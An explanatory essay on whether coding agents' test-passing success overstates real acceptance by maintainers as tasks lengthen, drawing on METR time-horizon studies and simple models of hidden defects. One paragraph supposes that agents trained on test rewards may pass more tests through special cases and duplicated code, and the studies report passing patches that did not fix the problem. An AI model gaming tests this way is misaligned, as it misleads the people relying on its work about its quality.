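# Whether the gap between benchmark and real-world coding success grows with task length

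## How coding agents are scored and what a time horizon measures

A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading and editing a software project's files and running commands. A person describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent works through many steps, usually without further help, until it submits its changes. In a project with several contributors, both agents and human programmers normally submit their work as a pull request, which is a proposed change to the codebase. A maintainer, who is responsible for the codebase and decides which changes go in, then accepts (merges) the pull request or sends it back.

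Maintainer review is slow, and two maintainers can disagree about the same change, so developers of AI models mostly score coding agents by test-only grading. They run a fixed set of automated tests on the submitted code and count the task as solved if the code passes.

### From a past fix to a pass or a fail

One example is the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) calls an industry standard. Its tasks come from large open-source projects such as the plotting library matplotlib and the web framework Django. Its makers kept only tasks with a clear description and a result that a program can check.

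Each task starts from a problem that a person has already solved. Somebody reported a bug or asked for a feature, a contributor wrote a pull request with a fix and some tests, and a maintainer merged it. The benchmark's makers restore the project to its state just before the merge. They give the agent the text of the original report and hold back the human fix and its tests. When the agent finishes, a script runs the held-back tests on its version of the project. Some of these tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, so a pass now indicates the problem is gone. Others passed all along, so a failure there means the agent has broken something that used to work. The agent gets credit only if every test passes, but its code doesn't have to resemble the human fix.

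This is cheap, and anyone can repeat it. But a pass only establishes that the code behaves correctly in the situations that the tests cover. Suppose the bug is that a function for reading dates crashes on 29 February. An agent's patch could pass every test and still give a maintainer good reasons to send it back:

- The new code is a tangle of nested conditions that takes ten minutes to understand.
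- The project has its own conventions for error messages and formatting, and the patch ignores them.
- The documentation still tells users that the function rejects 29 February.
- The agent added no test of its own for leap days, or added one that can never fail. The grading script runs the human contributor's tests, so this makes no difference to the score.
- The patch alters a shared function, and another part of the project, which no test covers, now gets wrong dates.
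- The leap-year rule now stands in two places, and whoever changes it next has to know about both.

The news summary *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers reject about half of the SWE-bench solutions that pass, because of code quality and conventions. Some of these problems matter more than others on long tasks. A clumsy variable name delays the next reader by a minute. Damage to untested code, or a rule duplicated in two places, can cause further errors in later work that builds on it, and a long task involves a lot of such work.

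### The time horizon, step by step

Pass rates are hard to compare across benchmarks, because 60 per cent on one set of tasks may be a greater achievement than 90 per cent on another. Once models pass nearly every task in a benchmark, the score also has little room to rise. Kwa and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit evaluator METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), proposed measuring models in units of human working time instead. They start from human task time, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the task.

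METR assembled 170 tasks to measure these times. Sixty-six were single steps of software work that take a person between one and 30 seconds, 97 were software tasks of one minute to 30 hours, and seven were machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. One eight-hour task is to adapt a program for testing trading strategies to run on graphics chips, aiming to make it 30 times faster. METR paid professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to attempt the tasks, and collected more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. The time for a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if three people need one, two and four hours, the task counts as a two-hour task. The researchers estimated the times for 21 tasks that no one had attempted.

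The researchers then run the model about eight times on each task. A program scores every run, and no maintainer reads the result. When the score is a number on a scale, such as the speed of the finished code, the researchers count the run as a success only if it meets a threshold they set at roughly human performance.

The researchers then fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

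p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human task time, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts any number into a probability. The fit gives each model a 50% time horizon, h, which is the task time at which its chance of success is one half, and a slope, β, which measures how steeply that chance falls as task time increases. With natural logarithms, the formula is equivalent to p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β, where p/(1 − p) is the odds of success.

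Suppose a hypothetical agent passes 80% of its runs on one-hour tasks, 50% on four-hour tasks and 20% on 16-hour tasks. Its odds of passing are 4 to 1, 1 to 1 and 1 to 4. The odds fall by a factor of four each time the task gets four times longer, so β is 1, and h is four hours. The curve also gives estimates for untested lengths, such as odds of 1 to 2 on an eight-hour task, or a one-in-three chance of passing. The 80% horizon, the task length at which the agent passes 80% of its runs, is one hour. Real data don't fit the curve exactly, so the regression finds the values of h and β that fit best.

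In the example, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between 1 and about 0.77. These slopes are shallow, so a modest change in the success rate moves the horizon a long way, and it matters a good deal whether "success" means passing the tests or satisfying a maintainer. From here on, "measured horizon" means the human task time at which a model passes the tests half the time, unless another success rate is given.

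### What the number does not mean

The time horizon is easy to misread. It does not measure how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to the FAQ in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts its estimates. Nor is the horizon the longest task a model can do, although *METR Time Horizons*, a summary by the AI research group Epoch AI, first describes it in similar terms before explaining the regression correctly. A model also does not have a 50% chance of success on every task at its horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on around another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

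The choice of whose time to measure matters more than any of this. METR's contractors were skilled but new to each task. When Kwa and colleagues tried their method on a small set of pull requests from METR's own codebase, contractors took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A job that takes a contractor two hours might therefore take a maintainer seven to 24 minutes. Agents succeeded on those pull requests about as often as the contractors' times predicted and less often than the maintainers' times predicted, so a two-hour horizon is best understood as two hours of a new hire's work.

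This complicates comparisons between studies, because they don't all measure task length the same way, and any claim about how something changes with task length depends on that measurement. The time estimates in SWE-bench Verified are meant to reflect how long a task would take someone who already knows the project. On that benchmark, Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of the best models doubled about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days on their own tasks for models of the same period. They suspect that the benchmark's estimates understate how long a contractor would need, especially on the easier tasks.

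### Where the measured trend stands

The best-known estimate, that time horizons double every seven months, comes from the 2025 paper, which covered models from GPT-2, with a horizon of two seconds, to OpenAI's o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes. The paper put the doubling time at 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Growth has since been faster. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 revision with 228 tasks, put the doubling time at 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

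By then the revised suite had too few long tasks to test the models well. It had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When a model passes almost every task, there is very little data to locate the task length at which its success rate would fall to half. In May 2026 METR added a notice to its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

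On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. The main figures here also come from press reports. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months and for the statement that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks of about one human work week. A doubling time of 3.6 months multiplies the horizon by about 10 in a year, compared with about 3.4 for a doubling time of 207 days.

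The work-week figure deserves more caution than the doubling time. Faisal gives no error range for it and says that the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

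The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons because many errors are common to all models. If every human time in the suite were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, and the doubling time would not change. This doesn't hold for errors that depend on task length. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which METR's public data could not confirm or rule out. If it did, the recorded times for long tasks are too short relative to the others, and the doubling time could be wrong.

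Multiplying the human time for a task by ten does not always raise its difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between two and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rose almost linearly with the logarithm. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. This uneven scale may account for part of any change in a model's performance between short and long tasks.

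Grading solutions only by tests may also introduce error into the measured horizon, and its effect on the trend depends on whether the error changes with task length. It might inflate agents' success by the same factor on a ten-minute fix as on a week-long project. Or defects that the tests miss might build up as tasks get longer, so that users would accept a smaller share of the passing solutions. In that case, the length of task that agents can complete to a standard users would accept may be growing more slowly than the measured horizon.

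## Stating the two models so that they predict different things

Suppose an agent passes the tests on 80% of one-hour tasks, and the people who wanted the work would accept 70% of those passing solutions as they stand. Its rate of real success is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%. In general, for one model on tasks of length t,

S_real(t) = S_test(t) × q(t)

S_test(t) is the share of attempts that pass the tests, and q(t) is the share of passing solutions that users would accept. The real horizon is the task length at which S_real falls to one half. The horizon ratio is the measured horizon divided by the real horizon, and it equals 1 if users would accept every passing solution.

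Multiplying the two shares counts every solution that fails the tests as unacceptable. This slightly understates how often agents write acceptable code, since good code sometimes fails tests. When METR (2026) had maintainers review agents' patches for SWE-bench issues, it also counted every patch that failed the tests as rejected.

For S_test, the logistic curve of the previous section can stay as it is. In a more convenient form it reads

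S_test(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the measured horizon and β the slope. The two models differ only in what they say about q.

### The same discount at every length

The constant-factor model sets q(t) = c, whatever the task length. To find the real horizon, set S_real to one half and solve for t:

c/(1 + (t/h)^β) = 1/2

(t/h)^β = 2c − 1

real horizon = h(2c − 1)^(1/β)

With c = 0.7 and β = 1, the real horizon is 0.4h and the horizon ratio is 2.5. If c and β stay the same across models, the real horizon is a constant fraction of the measured one, so the two horizons double at the same rate.

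In a note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) gives the horizon at any success rate p as h(1/p − 1)^(1/β). Setting p = 1/(2c) gives the real horizon just derived. If c = 0.625, then p = 0.8, so anyone who thinks users would accept five in eight passing solutions at every length can use METR's published 80% horizons as real horizons. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207 days.

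The horizon ratio also depends on the slope of the curve. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, refitted METR's data and got values of 1/β between 0.90 and 1.65 for the strongest models. With c = 0.7, the ratio would be 2.3 at the low end of that range and 4.5 at the high end. So if newer models had shallower curves, the gap between the horizons would grow even if users accepted the same share of passing solutions.

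Some of this variation is probably noise. METR's modelling note reports that a single slope for all models predicted results on unseen tasks better than a separate slope for each. A few odd failures can also change the horizon estimates substantially. When METR counted all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine and its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. If c = 0.625, that change alone cuts the horizon ratio from about ten to less than five.

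The formula is also very sensitive to c when c is close to one half. With β = 1, the horizon ratio is 1.25 at c = 0.9, 5 at c = 0.6 and 10 at c = 0.55. At c = 0.5 or below there is no real horizon, because users would reject at least half of the agent's work even on tasks that take a second. Maintainers reject roughly half of the passing solutions on SWE-bench, so values of c near one half are plausible. The lack of a horizon is still an odd result, and it comes from assuming that reviewers reject passing solutions at the same rate for a typo fix as for a week's work.

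A constant factor on the odds behaves better:

S_real/(1 − S_real) = k × S_test/(1 − S_test)

This moves the success curve towards shorter tasks without changing its slope. The real horizon is h × k^(1/β), which exists for any k above zero. With k = 0.4 and β = 1 it is again 0.4h. But the acceptance rate now falls with task length, from near 100% on very short tasks to 70% at the real horizon, 57% at the measured horizon, and close to 40% on very long tasks. So q can fall as tasks get longer while the horizon ratio stays the same from one model to the next.

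### Defects that build up

For the accumulating-defect model, suppose that an agent's passing solutions contain, on average, one disqualifying defect for every T hours of human task time. A disqualifying defect is one that the tests miss and that would lead the user to reject the solution. If the defects occur independently and at a steady rate, a task of length t has t/T of them on average, and the chance that it has none is

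q(t) = exp(−t/T)

With T = 8 hours, users would accept 88% of passing solutions to one-hour tasks, 37% to eight-hour tasks and under 1% to 40-hour tasks.

The real horizon now has to be found numerically, but it has a simple upper limit. The real success rate can't exceed the acceptance rate among passing solutions, exp(−t/T), which falls to one half at t = T × ln 2, or about 0.69T. If T is eight hours, the real horizon can't exceed about five and a half hours, even for an agent that passes every test on tasks of any length. Whatever the shape of q, if it is the same function of task length for every model, the real horizon can't exceed the length at which q is one half.

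Both effects could be present at once. Reviewers might reject a fixed share of work for reasons unrelated to length, and defects might also accumulate as tasks get longer, so that q(t) = c × exp(−t/T). The upper limit is then T × ln(2c), which is 2.7 hours for c = 0.7 and T = 8 hours.

Both models can fit a single pair of horizons. In METR's maintainer study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes by the tests and about eight minutes by the maintainers' decisions. With β = 1, those figures fit either a constant c of 0.58 or a rate of one disqualifying defect per 15 minutes of human task time. But if the factor is constant, maintainers would accept 58% of passing solutions at any task length, whereas if defects accumulate, they would accept 93% on a one-minute task and about 3% on a 50-minute task.

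These numbers are only illustrative. METR had to extrapolate its horizons because SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths. Fithian also found that difficulty stays flat as tasks lengthen from two to 30 minutes, so a large horizon ratio in this range may reflect only a modest difference in quality.

### What happens as the measured horizon grows

The next table shows three generations of a hypothetical model, with measured horizons of 4, 16 and 64 hours and β = 1. For comparison, Zhao's fits to METR's revised task suite put GPT-5 at about four hours and GPT-5.2 at about 17. Faisal reports a work week, or around 40 hours, for the newest models.

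| Assumption about q | Real horizon when h = 4 hours | Real horizon when h = 16 hours | Real horizon when h = 64 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant factor, c = 0.7 | 1.6 hours | 6.4 hours | 25.6 hours |
| Accumulating defects, T fixed at 8 hours | 2.1 hours | 3.8 hours | 4.9 hours |
| Accumulating defects, T always twice h | 2.1 hours | 8.5 hours | 34 hours |

When the measured horizon grows 16-fold, the real horizon also grows 16-fold if the factor is constant. If T is instead fixed at eight hours, the real horizon grows only 2.3-fold, and by then most of its possible growth has happened. At the reported doubling time of 3.6 months, the measured horizon would take a little over 14 months to grow 16-fold.

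If T is always twice h, the horizon ratio stays at 1.9 while the real horizon grows 16-fold. This happens even though defects build up with task length in every generation, as the accumulating-defect model predicts. For the middle generation, users would accept 94% of passing solutions to two-hour tasks but only 37% of those to 32-hour tasks.

So a gap that widens with task length for one model does not by itself slow the growth of the real horizon. Growth slows only if T grows more slowly than h. When T is a fixed multiple of h, q depends only on t/h, the task's length relative to what the model can do. S_real then depends only on t/h too, so it always reaches one half at the same fraction of h. With the constant factor on the odds, S_real also depends only on t/h, which is why the horizon ratio was fixed even though q fell.

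T could also grow more slowly than h. Suppose it doubles each time h quadruples, from 8 to 16 to 32 hours. The real horizon then rises sevenfold, from 2.1 to 6.0 to 15.3 hours. As h grows relative to T, the real horizon approaches its upper limit of 0.69T and ends up growing at T's pace, with twice the doubling time of the measured horizon. If T grew faster than h, the horizon ratio would shrink towards 1, and the real horizon would for a time grow faster than the measured one.

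### Two questions that sound like one

People who ask whether the gap grows with task length may therefore have either of two things in mind:

- Across task lengths: for a given model, does q fall as tasks get longer?
- Across model generations: as h rises, does T rise at least as fast?

The first matters to someone deciding today whether to give an agent a two-hour or a two-day job. The second determines whether the real horizon grows more slowly than the measured one, and therefore what date to forecast for agents doing useful work.

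Evidence on the first question does little to answer the second. Even if a study of one model proved that q falls with task length, the result would fit both accumulating-defect rows of the table equally well. Separating those rows requires comparing models on tasks of the same length. On eight-hour tasks, as h rises from 4 to 16 to 64 hours over three model generations, the share of attempts that pass the tests rises from 33% to 67% to 89%. If T stays at eight hours, users accept 37% of the passing solutions in every generation. If T is twice h, they accept 37%, then 78%, then 94%.

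This comparison isn't enough on its own either, because we also need to know whether q falls with task length. Under the constant-factor model, q on eight-hour tasks doesn't change between generations, which is harmless because q is no lower on longer tasks. If q does fall with length, the same result means that the real horizon is approaching a limit.

Kwa and colleagues separated two similar questions in their analysis of "messiness", a score for features such as limited resources and changing environments that make a task more like ordinary work. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier tasks of the same length, but their performance improved over time at a similar rate on both. Tests also scored the messy tasks, so this result is a parallel rather than direct evidence about T.

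There are arguments both for and against expecting T to keep up with h. One argument for it is that the care that prevents visible errors also prevents hidden ones. An agent that understands a codebase well enough to work on it for a week should also be better at following its conventions and not breaking untested parts. If each improvement cut both kinds of error by the same proportion, T and h would rise together. The argument against it is that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and is rewarded for success, works best where a program can score the result. If the reward is for passing tests, training directly improves h, and improves T only to the extent that good habits come with it. An agent may even pass more tests by adding special cases and duplicated code, which would raise h and lower T. The formulas don't show which of these effects is larger.

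### Why percentage points mislead

Reports on this subject often give the gap in percentage points, as the share of attempts that pass the tests minus the share that users would accept. In the notation used here, that is S_test × (1 − q). This difference depends on both the quality of the passing solutions and how many there are, and on long tasks the number matters more. If only 9% of attempts pass, the gap can't be more than nine points, however bad the code is.

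The table below shows this for a model with a measured horizon of 16 hours and β = 1, first with c = 0.7 and then with T = 32 hours.

| Task length | Pass the tests | q, constant factor | Gap, constant factor | q, accumulating defects | Gap, accumulating defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 hours | 91% | 70% | 27 points | 95% | 4 points |
| 16 hours | 50% | 70% | 15 points | 61% | 20 points |
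| 64 hours | 20% | 70% | 6 points | 14% | 17 points |
| 160 hours | 9% | 70% | 3 points | 0.7% | 9 points |

With a constant factor, the gap shrinks from 27 points to three even though the quality of passing solutions doesn't change. With accumulating defects, the gap rises and then falls. Someone who measured it only at 16 and 160 hours would conclude that the problem is smaller on long tasks, even though users would reject almost everything that passes at 160 hours. The acceptance rate, q, reflects the quality of passing solutions in both cases, staying constant in the first and falling in the second.

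The same arithmetic misleads in the opposite direction when models improve on a fixed set of tasks, because a constant factor makes the gap in points widen as test scores rise. In METR's raw figures, the gap between test passes and maintainers' approvals averaged 34.9 percentage points and widened by 15.5 points a year. If maintainers always accepted exactly half of the passing patches, the gap would widen that much whenever the test score rose by 31 points a year. The widening alone therefore doesn't show that quality declined.

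Tracking q is difficult when few attempts pass, because few solutions are left to review. For example, 100 attempts at 160-hour tasks would leave about nine. The tasks that the agent passes are also likely to be easier than others of the same length, perhaps with cleaner codebases and clearer instructions, which could make q look better on long tasks than it would be on a typical task of that length. A study can reduce these sampling problems with more attempts and a careful choice of tasks, but more data would not stop the gap in points from shrinking when few solutions pass.

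Success can fall with task length without the gap growing. Suppose a model has a measured horizon of four hours and users accept 70% of its passing solutions at every length. They would accept its work on 56% of one-hour tasks and 14% of 16-hour tasks. A manager who sees only accepted and rejected work could conclude that the agent's code gets worse on longer jobs. But all of the decline comes from S_test, which falls from 80% to 20%, and the measured horizon already accounts for that. Evidence for the accumulating-defect model has to concern the solutions that pass.

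### Ord's half-life and the defect rate

The accumulating-defect formula resembles Toby Ord's explanation of why agents fail on longer tasks. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. In this model, the probability of success decays exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent with a one-in-two chance of completing a one-day task has a one-in-four chance of completing a two-day task.

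Ord's model has one parameter where the logistic curve has two, so only Ord's model predicts a fixed ratio between the 80% and 50% horizons, ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or 0.32. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kwa and colleagues had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25, which Ord judged to be within the margin of error. He suggested that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which failing any one means failing the whole task, and that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

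T has the same mathematical form, but it describes other failures. Ord's half-life is about passing the tests, so it belongs to S_test. T is about defects in solutions that have already passed. Even perfect evidence for a half-life in test results would leave open whether q falls with task length. If both held, the two failure rates would simply add up:

1/(real horizon) = 1/h + 1/(T × ln 2)

An agent with a half-life of 16 hours and T = 8 hours would have a real horizon of 4.1 hours, close to the 3.8 hours in the earlier table. The shorter of the two limits mostly determines the real horizon, so lengthening the other has less and less effect.

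In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord gave up the constant failure rate and accepted an analysis that used a more flexible curve, exp(−(t/s)^κ). Here s sets the time scale, and κ sets whether the failure rate rises or falls as a task goes on, with κ = 1 giving a constant rate. The estimates of κ were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people, and they were below 1 for every model. Agents therefore do better on very long tasks than a half-life implies, and worse on very short ones. As models improved, s changed a great deal but κ barely changed.

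If undetected defects followed a curve of this kind, q would fall more slowly on long tasks than exp(−t/T) does. A fixed time scale s would still impose an upper limit on task length. With κ = 0.6 and s = 8 hours, q falls to one half at 4.3 hours. The limit would still rise in proportion to s, so the question about model generations would be the same as before, with s in place of T.

The data don't show that an agent's failure rate falls as it gets deeper into a task. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours. An agent would then succeed on 25% of 16-hour tasks, nearly all of them easy ones. It would succeed on 12.5% of 32-hour tasks, whereas a single constant failure rate for all tasks would give about 6% (25% squared). The overall curve flattens out even though the failure rate within each task stays constant. Ord raised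 this possibility in a footnote to the original paper. Zhao proved that any logistic horizon curve with β of 1 or less could arise from such a mixture, and that the curve is equally compatible with failure rates that rise within each task. Such mixtures are plausible because METR found that many tasks near GPT-5's horizon were either always solved or never solved.

A curve of q against task length has the same weakness. If it levels off on long tasks, agents may be avoiding defects as they go, or some projects may be more forgiving than others. Which explanation is right doesn't affect the calculation of the real horizon, which depends only on the average, but it does affect what would happen if an agent's task were made longer.

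Zhao's experiments suggest that lengthening a task can make a model less accurate on the same steps. They used chains of simple calculations, each starting from the result of the one before. An open model, Qwen3-8B, attempted 100 chains eight times each at two lengths, with the same first 24 steps in both. It got all 24 right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the chain continued to 48 steps. On a second model, gpt-oss-20b, with chains of 48 and 96 steps, the corresponding drop was 31.5 percentage points. The largest single cause in both models was the longer list of numbers in the prompt. These calculations are very different from software engineering, but large codebases and long specifications also make the input longer. If length also makes undetected defects more frequent, an hour of work within a long task produces more of them than an hour-long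 task does, and q falls faster than exp(−t/T).

### Can agents repair defects along the way?

The most serious objection to the accumulating-defect model is that it leaves out repair. A programmer on a week-long project rereads old code and fixes earlier mistakes, and an agent can do the same. The outcome depends on the number of defects left when the agent submits its work, which need not grow in proportion to the length of the task.

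The effect depends on how repair works. If an agent catches a fixed share r of its defects regardless of task length, T becomes T/(1 − r). Catching half doubles T, and catching nine in ten multiplies it by ten. The exponential shape and the upper limit both remain, though the limit moves to a greater length.

It is different if every defect gets its turn eventually. Suppose the agent introduces one defect per T hours of human task time and each lasts for D hours on average, also in human task time, before the agent finds and fixes it. If the chance of a fix is the same in every hour, the average number left at the end of a task is (D/T)(1 − exp(−t/D)), and

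q(t) = exp(−(D/T)(1 − exp(−t/D)))

On tasks much shorter than D, this is nearly exp(−t/T), because the agent has had no time to fix anything. On much longer tasks, the agent fixes defects as fast as new ones arrive, and q settles at exp(−D/T), which is 78% when T = 8 hours and D = 2 hours. With steady repair, the accumulating-defect model therefore becomes a constant-factor model for long tasks. If D is less than T × ln 2, q never falls to one half and the real horizon has no upper limit. Slower repair helps much less, and when T and D are both 8 hours, it raises the limit only from 5.5 hours to 9.5 hours.

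Agents have become better at recovering from mistakes that they can see. Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed runs from two models and found that a version of GPT-4 had repeated actions that didn't work in 12 of 31 failures, while OpenAI's later model o1 had done so in 2 of 32. But the defects that lower q, such as a duplicated rule, by definition set off no failing test. To repair them, an agent has to reread code that appears to work and judge it as a maintainer would. In the same sample of failures, agents still had trouble when they had no clear feedback or had to seek out relevant information themselves.

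## Comparing test passes with maintainers' decisions

To measure q, the acceptance rate among passing solutions, someone has to read code that passed the tests and decide whether to accept it. METR has published two such reviews. In August 2025, its own staff judged one agent's work on tasks of about an hour. In March 2026, it reported how maintainers had judged much smaller fixes by five models.

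### Fifteen solutions to hour-long tasks

METR's *Research Update* (2025) covers 18 tasks from two mature open-source projects, the JavaScript library stdlib-js and the Python testing tool hypothesis. The projects' developers had already completed these tasks for an earlier trial, taking 20 minutes to four hours on each and 1.3 hours on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the same tasks without seeing the developers' tests. It passed those tests in 38% of its runs, plus or minus 19 percentage points.

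For 15 of the tasks, the researchers picked one run per task at random and judged whether the project could merge the result without substantial extra work. The study uses this judgement as a proxy for real-world success. Four of the 15 solutions had passed the tests, and none was fit to merge. The table shows how many had each kind of problem.

| Problem | Solutions that failed the tests (11) | Solutions that passed (4) |
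|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, style-check or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other code quality problems | 64% | 50% |

Apart from the core function, the passing solutions had about as many problems as the failing ones. If the care that prevents visible errors also prevented hidden ones, the passing solutions should have had fewer problems. But only four solutions passed, so each one accounts for 25 percentage points of that group's results.

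One task was to write a function that cuts up a string without splitting an emoji. The agent's function passed all 26 tests and did the same thing as the human version, but it was longer, included redundant checks on its inputs, and didn't use an existing library function that would have done part of the work. The accompanying tests and documentation were also inadequate. The reviewers estimated that fixing these problems would take 15 minutes.

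That was the shortest repair time among the four passing solutions. Their repair times averaged 26 minutes, compared with 42 minutes for all 15. These are rough guesses, but 26 minutes is about a third of the 1.3 hours that the average task took a developer, so an acceptance rate of zero makes the agent's work look less useful than it was. Some of the problems may also have been easy to prevent. The agent's instructions included running any formatting checks but didn't mention the project's documentation, and METR says project-specific prompts with good examples might help close the gap.

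### Maintainers judge short fixes

For the 2026 study, METR recruited four active maintainers: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation generator Sphinx and one from the testing framework pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The human fixes for these tasks changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the 2025 review.

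The maintainers worked on GitHub as they normally would, in private copies of their projects restored to the time of the original bug. They either accepted each patch or requested changes, and acceptance serves as a stand-in for real-world success. They weren't told whether a person or a model had written a patch, though they may sometimes have guessed. They often saw several patches for the same task, but this didn't make them noticeably harsher or more lenient over time. The agents hadn't been asked to write tests, so the researchers told the maintainers to overlook missing ones, which favoured the agents.

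The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches, mixed in with the AI ones, that the projects had merged years before. They accepted only 68% of these human patches, but rated about 85% as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so most of the rejected ones were close. Each model's score is its acceptance rate divided by this 68% human baseline, so a model whose patches maintainers accept 34% of the time scores 50%.

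The division assumes that reviewers are as strict or as erratic with AI patches as with human ones. The comparison isn't quite fair to the agents, which had one attempt, while human contributors usually revise their work after feedback. The baseline comes from 47 patches, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 55% to 81%, and the study's error ranges don't include this uncertainty.

After the adjustment, the average gap between test passes and acceptances was 24.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. These two figures are enough to work out the average q. If A is the average share of attempts that pass the tests and M the share that maintainers accept,

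A − M = 34.9 and A − M/0.68 = 24.2

so A is about 58% and M about 23%. Maintainers therefore accepted about 39% of the passing patches, or 58% after the adjustment. The uncertainty in the baseline alone would allow anything from 49 to 72%.

Maintainers' fussiness over small details explains at most part of the gap. The researchers also applied a lower bar, counting passing patches that maintainers rated at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. By the same calculation, about 59% of passing AI patches met this bar, compared with 85% of human patches.

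The maintainers' main reasons for rejection fell into three groups: poor code quality, damage to other code, and failure to solve the original problem. The last is a reminder that tests can miss even the behaviour they are there to check. The mix changed from model to model:

- Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to solve the problem.
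- Claude Opus 4 gained few acceptances over 3.7 Sonnet. Many patches that would previously have failed the tests now passed, and maintainers rejected them only for their quality.
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved on code quality.
- OpenAI's GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

### Why slower improvement doesn't mean falling quality

From the oldest model to the newest, the adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score. This might mean that newer models improved more at passing tests than at writing acceptable code.

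The standard error is 5.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −1 to +20. Keeping only models that led the field at release, which removed GPT-5, reduced the difference to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The gap widened by 21 points a year on Sphinx and 24 on pytest, but narrowed by 12 on scikit-learn.

Even if the 9.6 points were exact, they wouldn't show that q had fallen. The same calculation, applied to the yearly changes, shows that the test score rose by about 28 points a year and the unadjusted acceptance rate by 12.5. If maintainers had accepted 58% of every model's passing patches, after adjustment, the gap would have widened by about 12 points a year, which is slightly more than it did. So q was roughly steady across these models, and may have risen a little.

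A steady q on the same tasks fits the constant-factor model, but it also fits the accumulating-defect model if T, the human task time per disqualifying defect, stays fixed. Newer models also passed more of the tasks, probably including harder ones. If those tasks were also harder to do cleanly, q could have stayed steady even if T rose.

### The horizons, model by model

METR also fitted success curves to the test results and to the maintainers' decisions. The table gives the resulting horizons and their ratios. The last two columns show the maintainers' horizon that each model of the gap predicts with β = 1. One model keeps the horizon ratio at 6.25, its value for Sonnet 4.5, and the other fixes T at ten minutes.

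| Model | Passing patches | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers | Horizon ratio | Predicted, constant factor | Predicted, T fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 min | 2 min | 2 | 0.6 min | 2.3 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min | 5.2 | 5.0 min | 5.3 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 min | 4 min | 8.8 | 5.6 min | 5.5 min |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min | 19.5 | 6.2 min | 5.6 min |
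| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 min | 8 min | 6.3 | 8.0 min | 5.8 min |

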